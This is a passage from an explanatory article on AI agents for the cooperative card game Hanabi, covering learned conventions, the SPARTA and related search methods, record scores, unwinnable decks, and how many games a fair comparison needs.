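Both figures describe the same agent, but the higher one counts the cards played in lost games and the lower one uses the zero rule. If lost games typically ended with 13 to 24 cards played, the 0.26-point difference means the agent lost between 1% and 2% of its games. It got a perfect score in 58.6% of all its games, compared with 52.6% for FireFlower, the previous best.

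Part of this success came from ordinary large-scale training. Foerster and colleagues also trained actor-critic agents with memory but without the public belief updates. Under the rule that counts cards in lost games, the better of these averaged 23.92 points, with 47.5% perfect games. The decoder averaged about a quarter of a point more under the same rule, and its share of perfect games was about 11 percentage points higher.

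The researchers identified some of the agent's conventions by reading through games. When the agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its newest card on the next turn in over 80% of cases. This convention is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. The researchers estimated that about 40% of the information players had about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

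### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster wanted the same benefit without having to track a public belief. Their Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) keeps the usual random exploration, but during training it also shows teammates the greedy action, the one the agent would have taken if it hadn't been exploring.

Suppose the agent's greedy action is to say "red", but exploration makes it discard its third card instead. The discard takes effect in the game, and on the next turn the partner's network receives both the discard and the greedy action. The partner can therefore learn what "red" indicates about its hand even from turns when the agent didn't say it. It can update its belief on the greedy action, which contains no randomness, so the ε terms in the formula above disappear.

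After training, the agent stops exploring and always takes the greedy action. The program enters that action as both the actual and the greedy action, so the players exchange no information beyond what the rules allow.

Hu and Foerster first tried this in a small game with two players, each holding one of two cards. The players can always get 8 points without communicating, but they can get 10 every time only if the first player's action reveals that player's card. Independent Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points, and adding the greedy action as an input raised the average to 9.97.

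For Hanabi, they compared SAD with two simpler agents that had the same kind of network and memory. One used independent Q-learning. The other used a value decomposition network (VDN), which estimates the team's future score as the sum of one estimate per player and adjusts them together. A fourth version added a side task to SAD, in which the network also had to predict hidden information about the game. Each training run used a single machine that simulated 6,400 games at a time, for up to 72 hours. The table gives the best of 13 runs for each method, under the zero rule:

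| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD | SAD with side task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.97 (50.5%) | 23.96 (50.3%) | 24.01 (52.4%) | 24.08 (56.1%) |
| 3 | 23.69 (40.3%) | 23.99 (50.4%) | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) |
| 4 | 22.76 (19.4%) | 23.79 (38.9%) | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.47 (33.9%) |
| 5 | 21.29 (4.9%) | 21.80 (5.0%) | 23.01 (13.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |

With two players, even independent Q-learning scored more than three points above Rainbow and slightly above the Bayesian Action Decoder. Most of the improvement over Rainbow therefore came from changes other than showing the greedy action, such as better memory and much more practice. Showing the greedy action made the clearest difference with five players, where it raised the average score over all 13 runs from 21.18 with VDN to 22.06. It made no difference with three players.

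The Bayesian Action Decoder had the highest perfect-game rate with two players, despite its lower average score. Hu and Foerster suggest this is because it trained under the rule that counts cards played in lost games. Under that rule, a risky play that might complete a perfect game loses fewer points if it fails.

With three or more players, SAD scored lower than WTFWThat. Hu and Foerster suggest this may be partly because SAD has no explicit way to explore different conventions. SAD makes signals easier to read during training, but the agent still has to come across a good convention by varying individual actions.

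### Later agents

Later agents reached similar scores without any special treatment of signals. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method that limits how much the policy can change in each update. They suspect that small changes help when several players learn at once, although they tested this in the video game StarCraft II, not Hanabi.

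They trained two versions for up to 10 billion turns. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic has the same information as the player. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), it also sees the player's own cards. This doesn't break the rules of the game, because the agent uses the critic only in training. The best runs scored as follows:

| Players | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.19 | 24.23 |
| 3 | 23.87 | 24.01 |
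| 4 | 23.06 | 23.71 |
| 5 | 22.54 | 23.16 |

The critic's extra information mattered more in larger teams. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 over all runs and IPPO averaged 20.75. With two players, IPPO did slightly better. MAPPO scored 0.15 points higher than the best version of SAD in both the two-player and the five-player game.

These results depend on the details of training. Grooten and colleagues' PPO agents averaged only 20.66 points in the easier game with visible cards. They learned from batches of about 1,000 turns. Yu and colleagues recommend large batches, so batch size may explain part of the difference.

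Near-perfect scores also depend on a great deal of practice. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that limited MAPPO to 64,000 games for each team size, less than a thousandth of the games that 10 billion turns allow. MAPPO's best averages during training were between 6.19 and 8.79 points. A small language model trained on data from 160 games averaged 8.3 points in one test setting and 12.3 in another, but it had already learned from large amounts of text.

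A more recent agent comes close to the hat codes because it has one built in. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first let their agents send each other messages directly, outside the rules of the game, so that they learn which messages are useful to a player who can't see their own hand. The researchers then remove the direct channel. To communicate, a player now works out a message for each teammate and sums the messages into a single hint, as in the hat codes. The agents then train further under these conditions.

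The best run averaged 24.91 points in four-player games, and 91% of its games were perfect. That average is more than a point above SAD's and about the same as WTFWThat's. The agents learned what to say, but the researchers supplied the summing trick that lets one hint inform three players, so the result doesn't show that agents can discover a hat code by themselves.

The comparison may not be exact either. The paper describes hands of five cards, although the official rules give each player four cards in a four-player game. One of its comparison agents was a version of SAD without the usual restrictions on hints, which presumably means it could give hints that matched no cards. If the best agent could also give such hints, it had more signals than the official rules allow.

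Other researchers raised the scores of learned agents by adding search during play. In Grooten and colleagues' overview of the best programs in 2022, the highest-scoring program for every team size used search.

### What the agents assume about their partners

All these agents learn with partners that use the same policy, but they rely on this in different ways:

| Agent | Help during training | What the partner must do in play |
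|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, ACHA | One network learns from the experience of every seat | Use signals as the network did in training |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | Players know each other's full policy and share a random seed | Use the same policy, seed and belief calculation |
| SAD | Players see their teammates' greedy actions | Take the action that the trained network rates highest |
| MAPPO | The critic sees the player's own cards | Use signals as the network did in training |
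| Wang and colleagues' agent | Players first exchange messages directly | Use the same messages and the same code for hints |

The Bayesian Action Decoder makes the assumption explicit. If a partner takes an action that the plan doesn't list for any possible hand, an exact update would give every hand a probability of zero, leaving the agent no belief to act on. The researchers prevent this by mixing in 1% of a simpler belief that ignores conventions, but this doesn't tell the agent what the partner meant.

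In the other agents, the assumption is implicit in the network's weights. An agent that has learned to play its newest card when it is told "red" will do so whoever gives the hint, but even a partner from another run of the same training method may mean something else by it. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022), two MAPPO agents that averaged over 23 points with copies of themselves scored only about 16 together.

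## Search on top of an agreed strategy

The hat codes and the learned agents follow a complete policy fixed before the game. A program can also search during the game. Before each move, it simulates how the game might continue after each possible action, and it departs from the policy if another action scores better in the simulations. Chess and Go programs do something similar, but search is harder in Hanabi because players don't know their own cards and because an unexpected move can mislead a partner who interprets it by the agreed policy.

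*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). SPARTA builds on a blueprint, a policy that all players agree on beforehand. Any policy can serve as the blueprint, and the Facebook team tried several, including SmartBot, the WTFWThat hat code and the learned agent SAD. According to a Facebook AI blog post (2019), even the best policy only roughly approximates the ideal choice in any particular situation, because it has to cover every situation in the game. Search can improve on the blueprint by computing a choice for the current situation alone.

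### When one player searches

In the simpler version, single-agent search, the players also agree that only one of them may depart from the blueprint. The searching player therefore knows exactly how its partner will act. In a two-player game it proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, it lists every hand it could be holding and works out the probability of each from the cards it can't see. With 25 kinds of card and five positions, there are at most 25⁵ hands, or nearly 10 million.
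2. When the partner acts, the searcher works out what the blueprint prescribes for a partner who sees each of these hands. It crosses out every hand for which the partner would have acted differently.
3. It also crosses out hands that contradict the literal content of a hint, and adjusts the probabilities as more cards come into view.
4. On its own turn, it draws hands from the list according to their probabilities. For each hand and each legal action, it simulates the rest of the game, with both players following the blueprint after that action.
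5. It averages the final scores for each action. If the best action beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points, it takes the best action. Otherwise it follows the blueprint.

The second step applies Bayes' rule. The searcher multiplies each hand's probability by the chance of the partner's action given that hand, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

- B′(h) = B(h) · π(a | h) / Σₖ B(k) · π(a | k)

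B(h) is the searcher's old probability for hand h, and B′(h) is the new one. π(a | h) is the probability that the partner, following policy π, takes action a when it sees hand h, and the sum runs over all hands k on the list. The paper's full formula also accounts for what the searcher observes next, such as the card its partner draws. If the blueprint has no randomness, π(a | h) is always 1 or 0, so the update removes some hands and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

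Suppose that a player could be holding any of three hands, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the partner says "red". Under the blueprint, the partner would say "red" on seeing the first or third hand but would discard on seeing the second. The player can therefore rule out the second hand, and the probabilities of the first and third rise to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

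Under the blueprint, the searcher would now play its newest card. In the simulations, playing it averages 24.8 points with the first hand and 22.0 with the third, or 24.0 overall. Discarding the oldest card averages 24.1 with either hand, so the searcher discards it. The partner will react to the discard according to the blueprint, even if it draws a false conclusion as a result. The simulations include that reaction, so a discard that badly misled the partner would have averaged less.

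To save time, the searcher drops an action once it has simulated it at least 100 times and the action is clearly worse than the best one. This and the 0.05-point threshold together cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten. A game still takes about two hours on a single processor core.

### The guarantee and its condition

Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't lower a team's average score, except through sampling error. The searcher always includes the blueprint's action among those it compares. If the estimates were exact, the chosen action would be worth at least as much as the blueprint's, assuming everyone followed the blueprint afterwards. The same is true the next time the player searches, so the improvements add up.

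In practice, an unlucky sample of simulations can make a poor action look good. The theorem limits the damage:

- average with search − average of the blueprint ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

T is the maximum number of turns in a game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per move. Halving the possible loss takes four times as many simulations per move.

For two-player Hanabi, T is 89, Δ is 25 and |A| is 20. With 10,000 simulations per move, the theorem guarantees only that search loses no more than 890 points, and the maximum score is 25. The searcher would need almost 800 billion simulations per move to guarantee a loss of less than a tenth of a point. The theorem therefore explains why search should help, but the evidence that it does comes from measured scores.

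The guarantee also requires the blueprint to be common knowledge. The searcher uses its partner's assumed policy to update its belief and to simulate the rest of the game, so it may get both wrong if the partner follows a different policy. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect knowledge of the other players' policies. They consider this reasonable for a team of factory robots or for self-driving cars made by one company, but not in general.

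### When both players search

When two players search independently, each assumes that the other is following the agreed blueprint strategy, but the other sometimes departs from it. This is true even if the players are copies of the same program.

Lerer and colleagues tested this in an appendix, with SmartBot as the blueprint. Without changes to the method, a player could end up crossing out every hand on its list, because its partner had done something that SmartBot would not have done on seeing any of them. The researchers therefore built some uncertainty about the partner's policy into the belief update. They tried three levels of uncertainty and varied how much better an action had to look before a player would depart from the blueprint:

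| Minimum gain for departing from the blueprint | Average score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 13.69–14.41 |
| 0.1 points | 22.41–23.62 |
| 0.2 points | 23.57–24.18 |
| 0.5 points | 23.83–24.02 |

SmartBot averages 22.99 points without search and 24.21 when one player searches. When both players searched and departed from SmartBot's strategy for any gain, the team scored about nine points less than without search. When they required a gain of at least 0.2 points, the team always did better than without search, but no setting beat having only one player search.

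Multi-agent search solves this problem by having the players agree on the search procedure as well as the blueprint, so that each can reconstruct what the other's search would have chosen. Facebook AI illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice searches as before and takes action A.
2. Bob goes through every hand he might be holding. For each one, he runs the search that Alice would have run on seeing it, and he keeps the hand only if that search chooses A. He then runs his own search with the remaining hands and takes action B.
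3. Alice now has to work out which of her possible hands would have led Bob to choose B. Bob's choice depended on which hands he thought he might have, so she must first repeat all his calculations from step 2, even though she can see his cards.

The reconstruction has to match the original search exactly. The simulations draw hands and cards at random, and when two actions are almost equally good, a different sample can change which one ranks higher. Bob might then conclude that Alice would have acted differently if she had seen his actual hand, and wrongly rule that hand out. To prevent this, the players use the same random seed, so their simulations produce identical results.

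Repeating a search for up to 10 million possible hands would take far too long, so the players agree on a limit above which they will not reconstruct a search. If Alice searches on the first turn, the number of possible hands is usually over the limit, and Bob follows the blueprint for now. Her action and later events rule out many hands. A hint might reduce 10 million to 100,000. Once the number is within the limit, both players reconstruct Alice's search, and Bob can then search too. The number depends only on common knowledge, so both players always know who is searching and who is following the blueprint.

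With SmartBot as the blueprint and a budget of 10,000, players could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one of them searched. The average score rose from 24.21 to 24.48, but this took more than 1,000 times as many simulations and about 90 hours of processor time per game instead of two.

### What search added to each blueprint

The table shows two-player averages, with perfect-game rates in brackets. The budget for multi-agent search was 2,000. Lerer and colleagues trained the Q-learning agent themselves.

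| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Q-learning agent | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

When one player used search, the hand-written SmartBot outscored every learned agent of the time that played without it. The weakest blueprint gained the most from search and SAD gained the least, but SAD still had the highest final score.

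In larger teams, the researchers let only one player search, because the computation needed for multi-agent search rises steeply with the number of cards each player sees. Search raised WTFWThat's average from 24.20 to 24.83 points with three players, from 24.83 to 24.96 with four and from 24.89 to 24.94 with five. Its perfect-game rate with three players rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. SAD with search averaged 24.61, 24.49 and 23.91 for the same team sizes, so WTFWThat kept its lead. With two players, search raised WTFWThat's average from 19.45 to 22.78, still slightly below SmartBot without search.

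The team also tried to get the benefit of search without the computation by training a neural network, CloneBot, to imitate the searching player's choices in 1.3 million games with SmartBot as the blueprint. CloneBot averaged 23.32 points without search, about a quarter of the way from SmartBot's 22.99 to the 24.21 it reached with one searching player. When CloneBot was the blueprint for one searching player, the average rose to 24.37.

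A team that uses search still takes most of its moves from the blueprint, the strategy its players agreed on. According to *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), SPARTA departs from the blueprint on only a handful of turns per game.

### RL search: changing several moves together

SPARTA searches for a better next move, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. It therefore misses pairs of moves that are good only in combination, such as the finesse. Telling Carol about her red 2 is a good move if Bob responds by playing his red 1, but Bob may not do that under the blueprint. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022) compared SPARTA with a search method designed to find such combinations. On the same 100 deals, the new method completed 29 finesses and SPARTA completed three, though expert human players use the move far more often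 than either.

Each of the first player's 20 actions can have any of 20 replies, so there are 20²⁰ ways to choose the replies, or about 10²⁶, which is too many to check. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RL search, which avoids listing them by training the blueprint's neural network further during the game. Similar situations share the same network, so what it learns from one carries over to others.

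In the multi-agent version, the search starts from the public belief, which uses only common knowledge. It simulates games from the current position and adjusts a copy of the network in 10,000 small steps. It then compares the adjusted policy with the blueprint in 10,000 simulated games. If the adjusted policy scores at least 0.035 points higher, all players use it for their next move. Because this policy covers both players' moves, it can pair a hint with an unusual response.

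Every player could in principle run this search independently and get the same result, since it uses no private information. To keep the engineering simple, the researchers ran it once in their experiments and gave the resulting policy to all players.

The blueprint averaged 24.23 points over 2,000 two-player games. Multi-agent SPARTA raised this to 24.61, with 75.5% perfect games, and multi-agent RL search to 24.62, with 75.9%. The researchers acknowledge that the difference is well within the margin of error, and suggest that the blueprint was already too strong for the extra search to matter much.

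In a harder version of the game, with at most two hint tokens instead of eight, RL search averaged 23.76 points and SPARTA 23.67. That difference is less than twice its standard error, but RL search got a perfect score in 31.0% of games and SPARTA in 26.9%, a gap that chance would not readily explain. This is some evidence that coordinated departures from the blueprint are useful when hints are scarce.

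With one player searching, RL search takes 69 seconds to look one move ahead, while SPARTA takes four seconds on less hardware. But RL search takes only 88 seconds to look three moves ahead, which would take SPARTA impractically long.

### Learned Belief Search: approximating the belief

SPARTA's other limitation is the list of possible hands, which grows very quickly with the number of hidden cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced it with an estimate and shortened the simulations. Their method makes three changes to single-agent search:

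- A neural network generates plausible hands for the searcher, one card at a time from oldest to newest. It learns to do this from games in which both players follow the blueprint.
- Each simulation stops after a fixed number of moves, 16 in the main experiments. The blueprint's own estimate of the points still to come stands in for the rest of the game.
- The blueprint's memory stores only public information. The searcher can therefore switch to another possible hand without replaying the game from the start to find out what each player would remember.

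SPARTA raised a blueprint's average score from 24.08 to 24.52 points and took 215 seconds per game. Learned Belief Search raised it to 24.48 in 47 seconds. With six cards per player, SPARTA took 1,747 seconds and Learned Belief Search took 42. With seven, SPARTA ran out of memory, but Learned Belief Search raised the average from 23.67 to 24.26.

The network learns from games without search, so its estimates are accurate only if the partner follows the blueprint. When both players used the method independently, the average score was 24.34, lower than with one searcher but higher than with none. The loss was much smaller than in the worst of Lerer and colleagues' tests, where players departed from SmartBot's policy for any gain, however small.

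Hu and colleagues also applied SPARTA to blueprints of different strengths, all from the same training method:

| Blueprint's training | No search | One player searches with SPARTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15.38 | 19.53 |
| 5 hours | 22.99 | 24.16 |
| 20 hours | 24.08 | 24.52 |
| 72 hours, larger network | 24.42 | 24.66 |

Search added more than four points to the weakest blueprint, but the result was well below what the other blueprints scored without search. Search can correct individual moves, but a team with poor conventions remains far from 25 points. Search on the strongest blueprint produced the highest published two-player average, 24.66.

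### The best published scores

A more recent program, Ataraxos, comes close to that record. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues developed it mainly for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and applied the same techniques to Hanabi (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Like Learned Belief Search, it estimates the hidden cards with a neural network. But when a different action scores better in the simulations, it makes only a limited change to the policy for that move, much like one more training step. All players can search this way, and the average score rose with each additional player who did.

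An earlier version of this idea, in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, averaged 24.62 points with two players and took about two seconds per move, roughly a hundred times faster than multi-agent SPARTA or RL search.

The table gives the highest published averages under the official rules. The last column leaves out programs with a built-in hat code.

| Players | Highest average | Perfect games | Method | Source | Highest without a hat code |
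|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.66 | Not reported | SPARTA on a learned blueprint | Hu and colleagues | 24.66 |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% | Ataraxos | Sokota and colleagues | 24.86 |
| 4 | 24.96 | 96.4% | SPARTA on WTFWThat | Lerer and colleagues | 24.85 |
| 5 | 24.94 | 95.5% | SPARTA on WTFWThat | Lerer and colleagues | 24.41 |

The two-player record is effectively a tie, since Ataraxos averaged 24.654 with a standard error of 0.007. It got a perfect score in 77.5% of its two-player games.

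Sokota and colleagues claim that Ataraxos sets a new record for every team size, but they compare it only with RL search and another learned agent. The claim holds for three players, but the 2019 combination of a hat code and search still scores higher with four and five, by about half a point with five. Wang and colleagues' agent, which has a built-in hat code, also scores higher than Ataraxos with four players, averaging 24.91, although it may have played under looser rules.

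### Facebook's claim to exceed elite human play

In its post of 6 December 2019, Facebook AI announced that its program was the first to exceed elite human performance in Hanabi, "as judged by experienced players who have evaluated it". The post doesn't say who these players were, how many took part or how they made the comparison.

Lerer and colleagues report that there are no reliable statistics on how well top Hanabi players do. Highly experienced players suggested to them that the best pairs might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of two-player games when they aim for one. Their program got a perfect score in 75.5% of games, although its search maximised the average score rather than the chance of a perfect game.

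If the players' estimate is right, the program was better than the best human pairs, but the estimate is only an informed guess. A proper test would give human pairs and pairs of programs the same shuffled decks and compare their scores over many games. Neither the post nor the paper reports such a test.

Such a test would also compare only teams whose members had agreed on everything beforehand. The post reports only self-play results, in which every player uses the same blueprint and search algorithm. Vanian (2019), in *Facebook’s A.I. Masters the Card Game Hanabi*, a report for Fortune on the same day, described the programs as "sharing information with each other" while they evaluate their options. During the game, the programs communicate only through their moves, but they share a blueprint, search procedure and random seed from the start.

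The post reports that, in informal tests, search made the programs more robust in unexpected situations "such as when playing with humans", but it gives no scores. It describes cooperation with partners who use unfamiliar conventions as a problem for future research. The effect is plausible, since a searching player can reconsider a move that the blueprint gets wrong in an unfamiliar position. But the belief update still relies on the blueprint. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that a single unexpected move by a human partner can leave SPARTA with no possible hands and end the search.

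## How high a score can go and what the last points mean

No strategy can average 25 points in Hanabi, because some shuffles rule out a perfect score. Cox and colleagues give the example of a deck with all fifteen 1s at the bottom. Mark van den Bergh's bachelor's thesis, *Hanabi* (2015), shows that a five-player team can score at most 19 with that deck. Nobody can play a card successfully until the first 1 is drawn, when only 14 cards remain in the deck. Players draw a card after each play, so the 14th play empties the deck. Each player then has one more turn, which adds at most five points.

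A deck like this comes up about once in 2.25 trillion shuffles. Less extreme deck orders can also be unwinnable, and their frequency limits how close to 25 an average score can get.

### Decks that no team can win

The team in the example above runs out of turns, but Van den Bergh shows that a team can also run out of space in its hands for the cards it needs. Suppose the deck in a two-player game starts with all five 5s, followed by all ten 4s. One player starts with the 5s and the other with five 4s. The second player can safely discard duplicates until they hold one 4 of each colour. Both hands then contain only cards that the team needs later but can't play yet. Once the hint tokens run out, someone has to give up one of those cards.

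By the same count, a five-player team has only ten spare cards to discard, compared with 17 for a two-player team, and misplayed cards also use up this allowance. But the five-player team can hold 20 cards at a time, while the two-player team can hold only ten.

A deck is winnable if some sequence of moves leads to 25 points. Van den Bergh proves that hiding players' own cards from them doesn't change which decks are winnable, because they might still make the right moves by luck. The share of winnable decks is therefore an upper limit on how often any program can get a perfect score, but a program may have no way of knowing which moves are right.

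Van den Bergh calculated this share exactly for a much smaller game, with one player and the ten cards of a single colour. If the player can hold only one card, 5,934 of the 75,600 possible orders are winnable, or 7.8%. With a hand of five cards, the share is 87.8%. That hand has room for every card the player needs, so the other 12% of orders are unwinnable only because the player has six turns to make five plays.

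He gives no figure for the real game. His method stores results for smaller decks in tables, which soon become too large for a computer's memory. A 12-card deck with two copies of each of six kinds has over seven million possible orders, and the full deck has about 10⁵⁶. He suggests estimating the share by simulation instead.

Every deck that a program wins is winnable, so the share of unwinnable decks can't be larger than the share of games the best program fails to win, apart from sampling error. The rates below are from Ataraxos for two and three players, and from WTFWThat with search for four and five.

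| Players | Cards the team can hold | Cards it can afford to discard or misplay | Perfect-game rate | Unwinnable decks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 95.5% | 4.5% |

The limit for two players is probably far too high. In early 2019, when the Bayesian Action Decoder's 58.6% was the best rate, the same reasoning would have given a limit of 41.4%. The limit has since fallen because programs improved, and it may well fall further.

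### Why winnability is hard to decide

A cleverer method might decide whether a given deck is winnable without trying every sequence of moves. *Hanabi is NP-complete, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (Baffier, Chiu and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for a generalised version of the game, no such method is likely to be fast for every deck. This version allows any number of colours and ranks, and its single player knows the order of the entire deck and needs no hints. The player draws one card at a time and plays it, discards it or stores it in a hand of limited size.

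"NP-complete" means that checking whether a proposed list of moves wins is easy, but finding such a list is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method that could quickly decide whether any given deck is winnable would also quickly solve many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof translates a problem already known to be hard into Hanabi by building a deck that the player can win exactly when the original problem has a solution.

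The difficulty comes from deciding which copies of a card to keep. If the deck has only one copy of each card, the player can't discard any card and still win. The best strategy is to play each card as soon as possible and store the rest, and the deck is winnable if the number of stored cards never exceeds the limit. A deck with a single colour is also easy, even with many duplicates. For this case, Baffier and colleagues first rule out copies that come too late to be useful, then play the last remaining copy of each rank.

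With several colours and duplicates, the choices affect each other. A player who keeps a green 2 may lack room for a blue 4 later. If the player discards it, they have to wait for the other green 2 and store the higher green cards in the meantime. The problem is NP-complete even if the player can store only two cards and the deck has no more than two copies of each. With three copies, it is NP-complete even if the player can store only one card. Onoprienko (2025) has since determined the smallest parameters at which the one-player game remains hard, in *NP-completeness of Hanabi game with minimal parameters*.

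NP-completeness describes how the work can grow as decks get larger, so it doesn't settle how hard the 50-card game is. A deck of fixed size has a fixed number of possible orders, and Baffier and colleagues point out that exhaustive search can technically answer such questions in constant time, though that constant may be enormous. The NP-completeness result also concerns the hardest decks, and a typical shuffle may be easy to decide. The one-player model has no turn limit, since the player can play several stored cards in a row, so it covers decks that fail for lack of room but not those that fail because players run out of turns.

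### Players who look at their own cards

Cox and colleagues compared their codes with a team of five cheaters, who look at their own hands and choose moves by the same list of priorities as the information strategy. Over a million games, the cheaters averaged 24.87 points. They scored 25 in 91% of games and 24 in another 6%.

Cox and colleagues asked whether a legal strategy could score higher than 24.87. WTFWThat did, averaging 24.89 points without search and 24.94 with it. An undated GitHub page titled *Hanabi*, by the user giove91, reports 24.95 points and 95.9% perfect games for a program called deltahanabi, but doesn't give the number of games.

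Honest players can beat these cheaters because the cheaters know their cards but don't plan. A cheater with two playable cards always plays the one they have held longer. If the older card is a blue 5 and the newer one is a green 1, they play the 5, even if three teammates are waiting for the 1. If they have to discard and none of their cards is dead or has a duplicate in someone's hand, they discard the oldest one that isn't the last of its kind, whatever its rank. They may discard a red 2 when a red 4 would have been a smaller risk.

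The score of 24.87 comes from one simple rule played with open cards. The true upper limit is what a team would score if it saw every card and also made the best possible moves.

### Average score and perfect games

With two, three and four players, SmartBot has a higher average score than FireFlower but a lower perfect-game rate. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average score in imperfect games.

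| Players | Program | Average | Perfect games | Average in other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SmartBot | 22.99 | 29.6% | 22.1 |
| 2 | FireFlower | 22.56 | 52.6% | 19.9 |
| 3 | SmartBot | 23.12 | 13.8% | 22.8 |
| 3 | FireFlower | 21.05 | 40.2% | 18.4 |
| 4 | SmartBot | 22.19 | 2.1% | 22.1 |
| 4 | FireFlower | 21.78 | 26.5% | 20.6 |

FireFlower wins far more often, but does worse when it doesn't win. Some of this comes from how much risk a program takes. Suppose a team is sure of 24 points if it plays safely, and a gamble would give it 25 with probability p. If the team has already made two mistakes, a failed gamble scores zero, so gambling raises the average only if 25p is more than 24, meaning p is above 96%. If the team has made fewer than two mistakes and a failed gamble would leave it with 23 points, p only has to be above 50%. A program designed only to maximize perfect games should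 gamble in both cases, however small p is.

SmartBot has a setting that allows uncertain plays. According to Bard and colleagues, it increases perfect games but lowers the average score with three or more players, so they turned it on only for two-player games, where it improves both. Neither measure is the correct one. Every point counts toward the official score, but they noticed that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.

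For the strongest programs, average score and the rate of perfect games measure nearly the same thing. With search, WTFWThat averages 24.96 points in four-player games and misses a perfect score in 3.6% of them. Those imperfect games fall short by about 1.1 points on average, so most must end at 24.

### How many games a comparison needs

Differences between top programs are now so small that luck in the shuffle can hide them. The information strategy's results show how much scores vary from game to game. It scored 25 in 76% of games, 24 in 18%, 23 in 5% and 22 in 1%. From these rounded shares:

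- average = 25 − (0.18 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.01 × 3) = 24.69
- variance = (0.18 × 1² + 0.05 × 2² + 0.01 × 3²) − 0.31² ≈ 0.37
- standard deviation = √0.37 ≈ 0.61

The standard deviation measures how far a single game's score typically falls from the average. The standard error of the average is smaller, because it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. If two programs, each with a standard deviation of 0.61, play n games each on separate shuffles, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.61 × √(2/n).

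A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference only if it is at least twice its standard error. Fickinger and colleagues reported 24.61 points for multi-agent SPARTA and 24.62 for their own search method. For a difference of 0.01 to meet this standard:

- 2 × 0.61 × √(2/n) = 0.01
- n ≈ 30,000 games per program

They ran 2,000 games per program, enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 points, assuming the spread used here. Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 games, enough to detect about 0.05 points, and more as improvements become smaller.

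Even 30,000 games are probably too few for this comparison. Fickinger and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03, which imply that their scores varied more than the information strategy's. By the same calculation, the comparison would need roughly 100,000 games. Occasional lost games could explain the wider spread. The information strategy never loses a game outright, but if it scored zero once in every thousand games, its variance would rise by about 0.6, more than doubling. Testing both programs on the same shuffles should reduce the number of games needed, since a bad deck would tend to hurt both.

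### Where there is still room

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better methods from worse ones. Hanabi's self-play score is saturated for four and five players. The records of 24.96 and 24.94 out of 25 leave at most 0.04 and 0.06 points to gain, and some of that is out of reach because some decks are unwinnable.

The remaining points come largely from awkward decks. A bot developer's post on Will's Blog, also titled *Hanabi*, describes how, with stronger conventions, the game becomes about preparing for bad decks and reacting to them. Some decks allow a perfect score only if the important cards are spread evenly across the players' hands. A program that gets a perfect score with such a deck has managed its cards well, but it may not communicate any better than one that scores 24.

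The three-player record of 24.86 leaves a little more room for improvement, since the best program misses a perfect score in a tenth of its games. The two-player record of 24.66 leaves the most. A perfect score may be impossible in some of the games that fall short, but better conventions could help with the others.

Programs that have to find their own conventions also have more room to improve. With five players, the best of these still scores about half a point below the record. A few hundred games would be enough to measure that gap if the scores vary as little as the information strategy's.

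Harder versions of the game spread the scores out again. Fickinger and colleagues introduced their two-token version because near-perfect scores made methods difficult to tell apart. In that version, multi-agent search added 0.77 points to the blueprint's average, twice as much as in the normal game. According to the deltahanabi page, the program's perfect-game rate with five players falls from 95.9% to 65.7% when the game includes a sixth colour with only one copy of each card. Some of the drop may be due to unwinnable decks, since losing any card of the new colour rules out a perfect score.

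## Why a high self-play score depends on prior agreement

Every record score so far comes from a team that agreed on its policy before the first deal. Self-play training looks for the policy p with the highest J(p, p), its average score when paired with a copy of itself. When p is paired with a policy q that somebody else wrote or trained, the average score is J(p, q). Training does not use J(p, q), so a program can have a very high J(p, p) and a J(p, q) close to zero.

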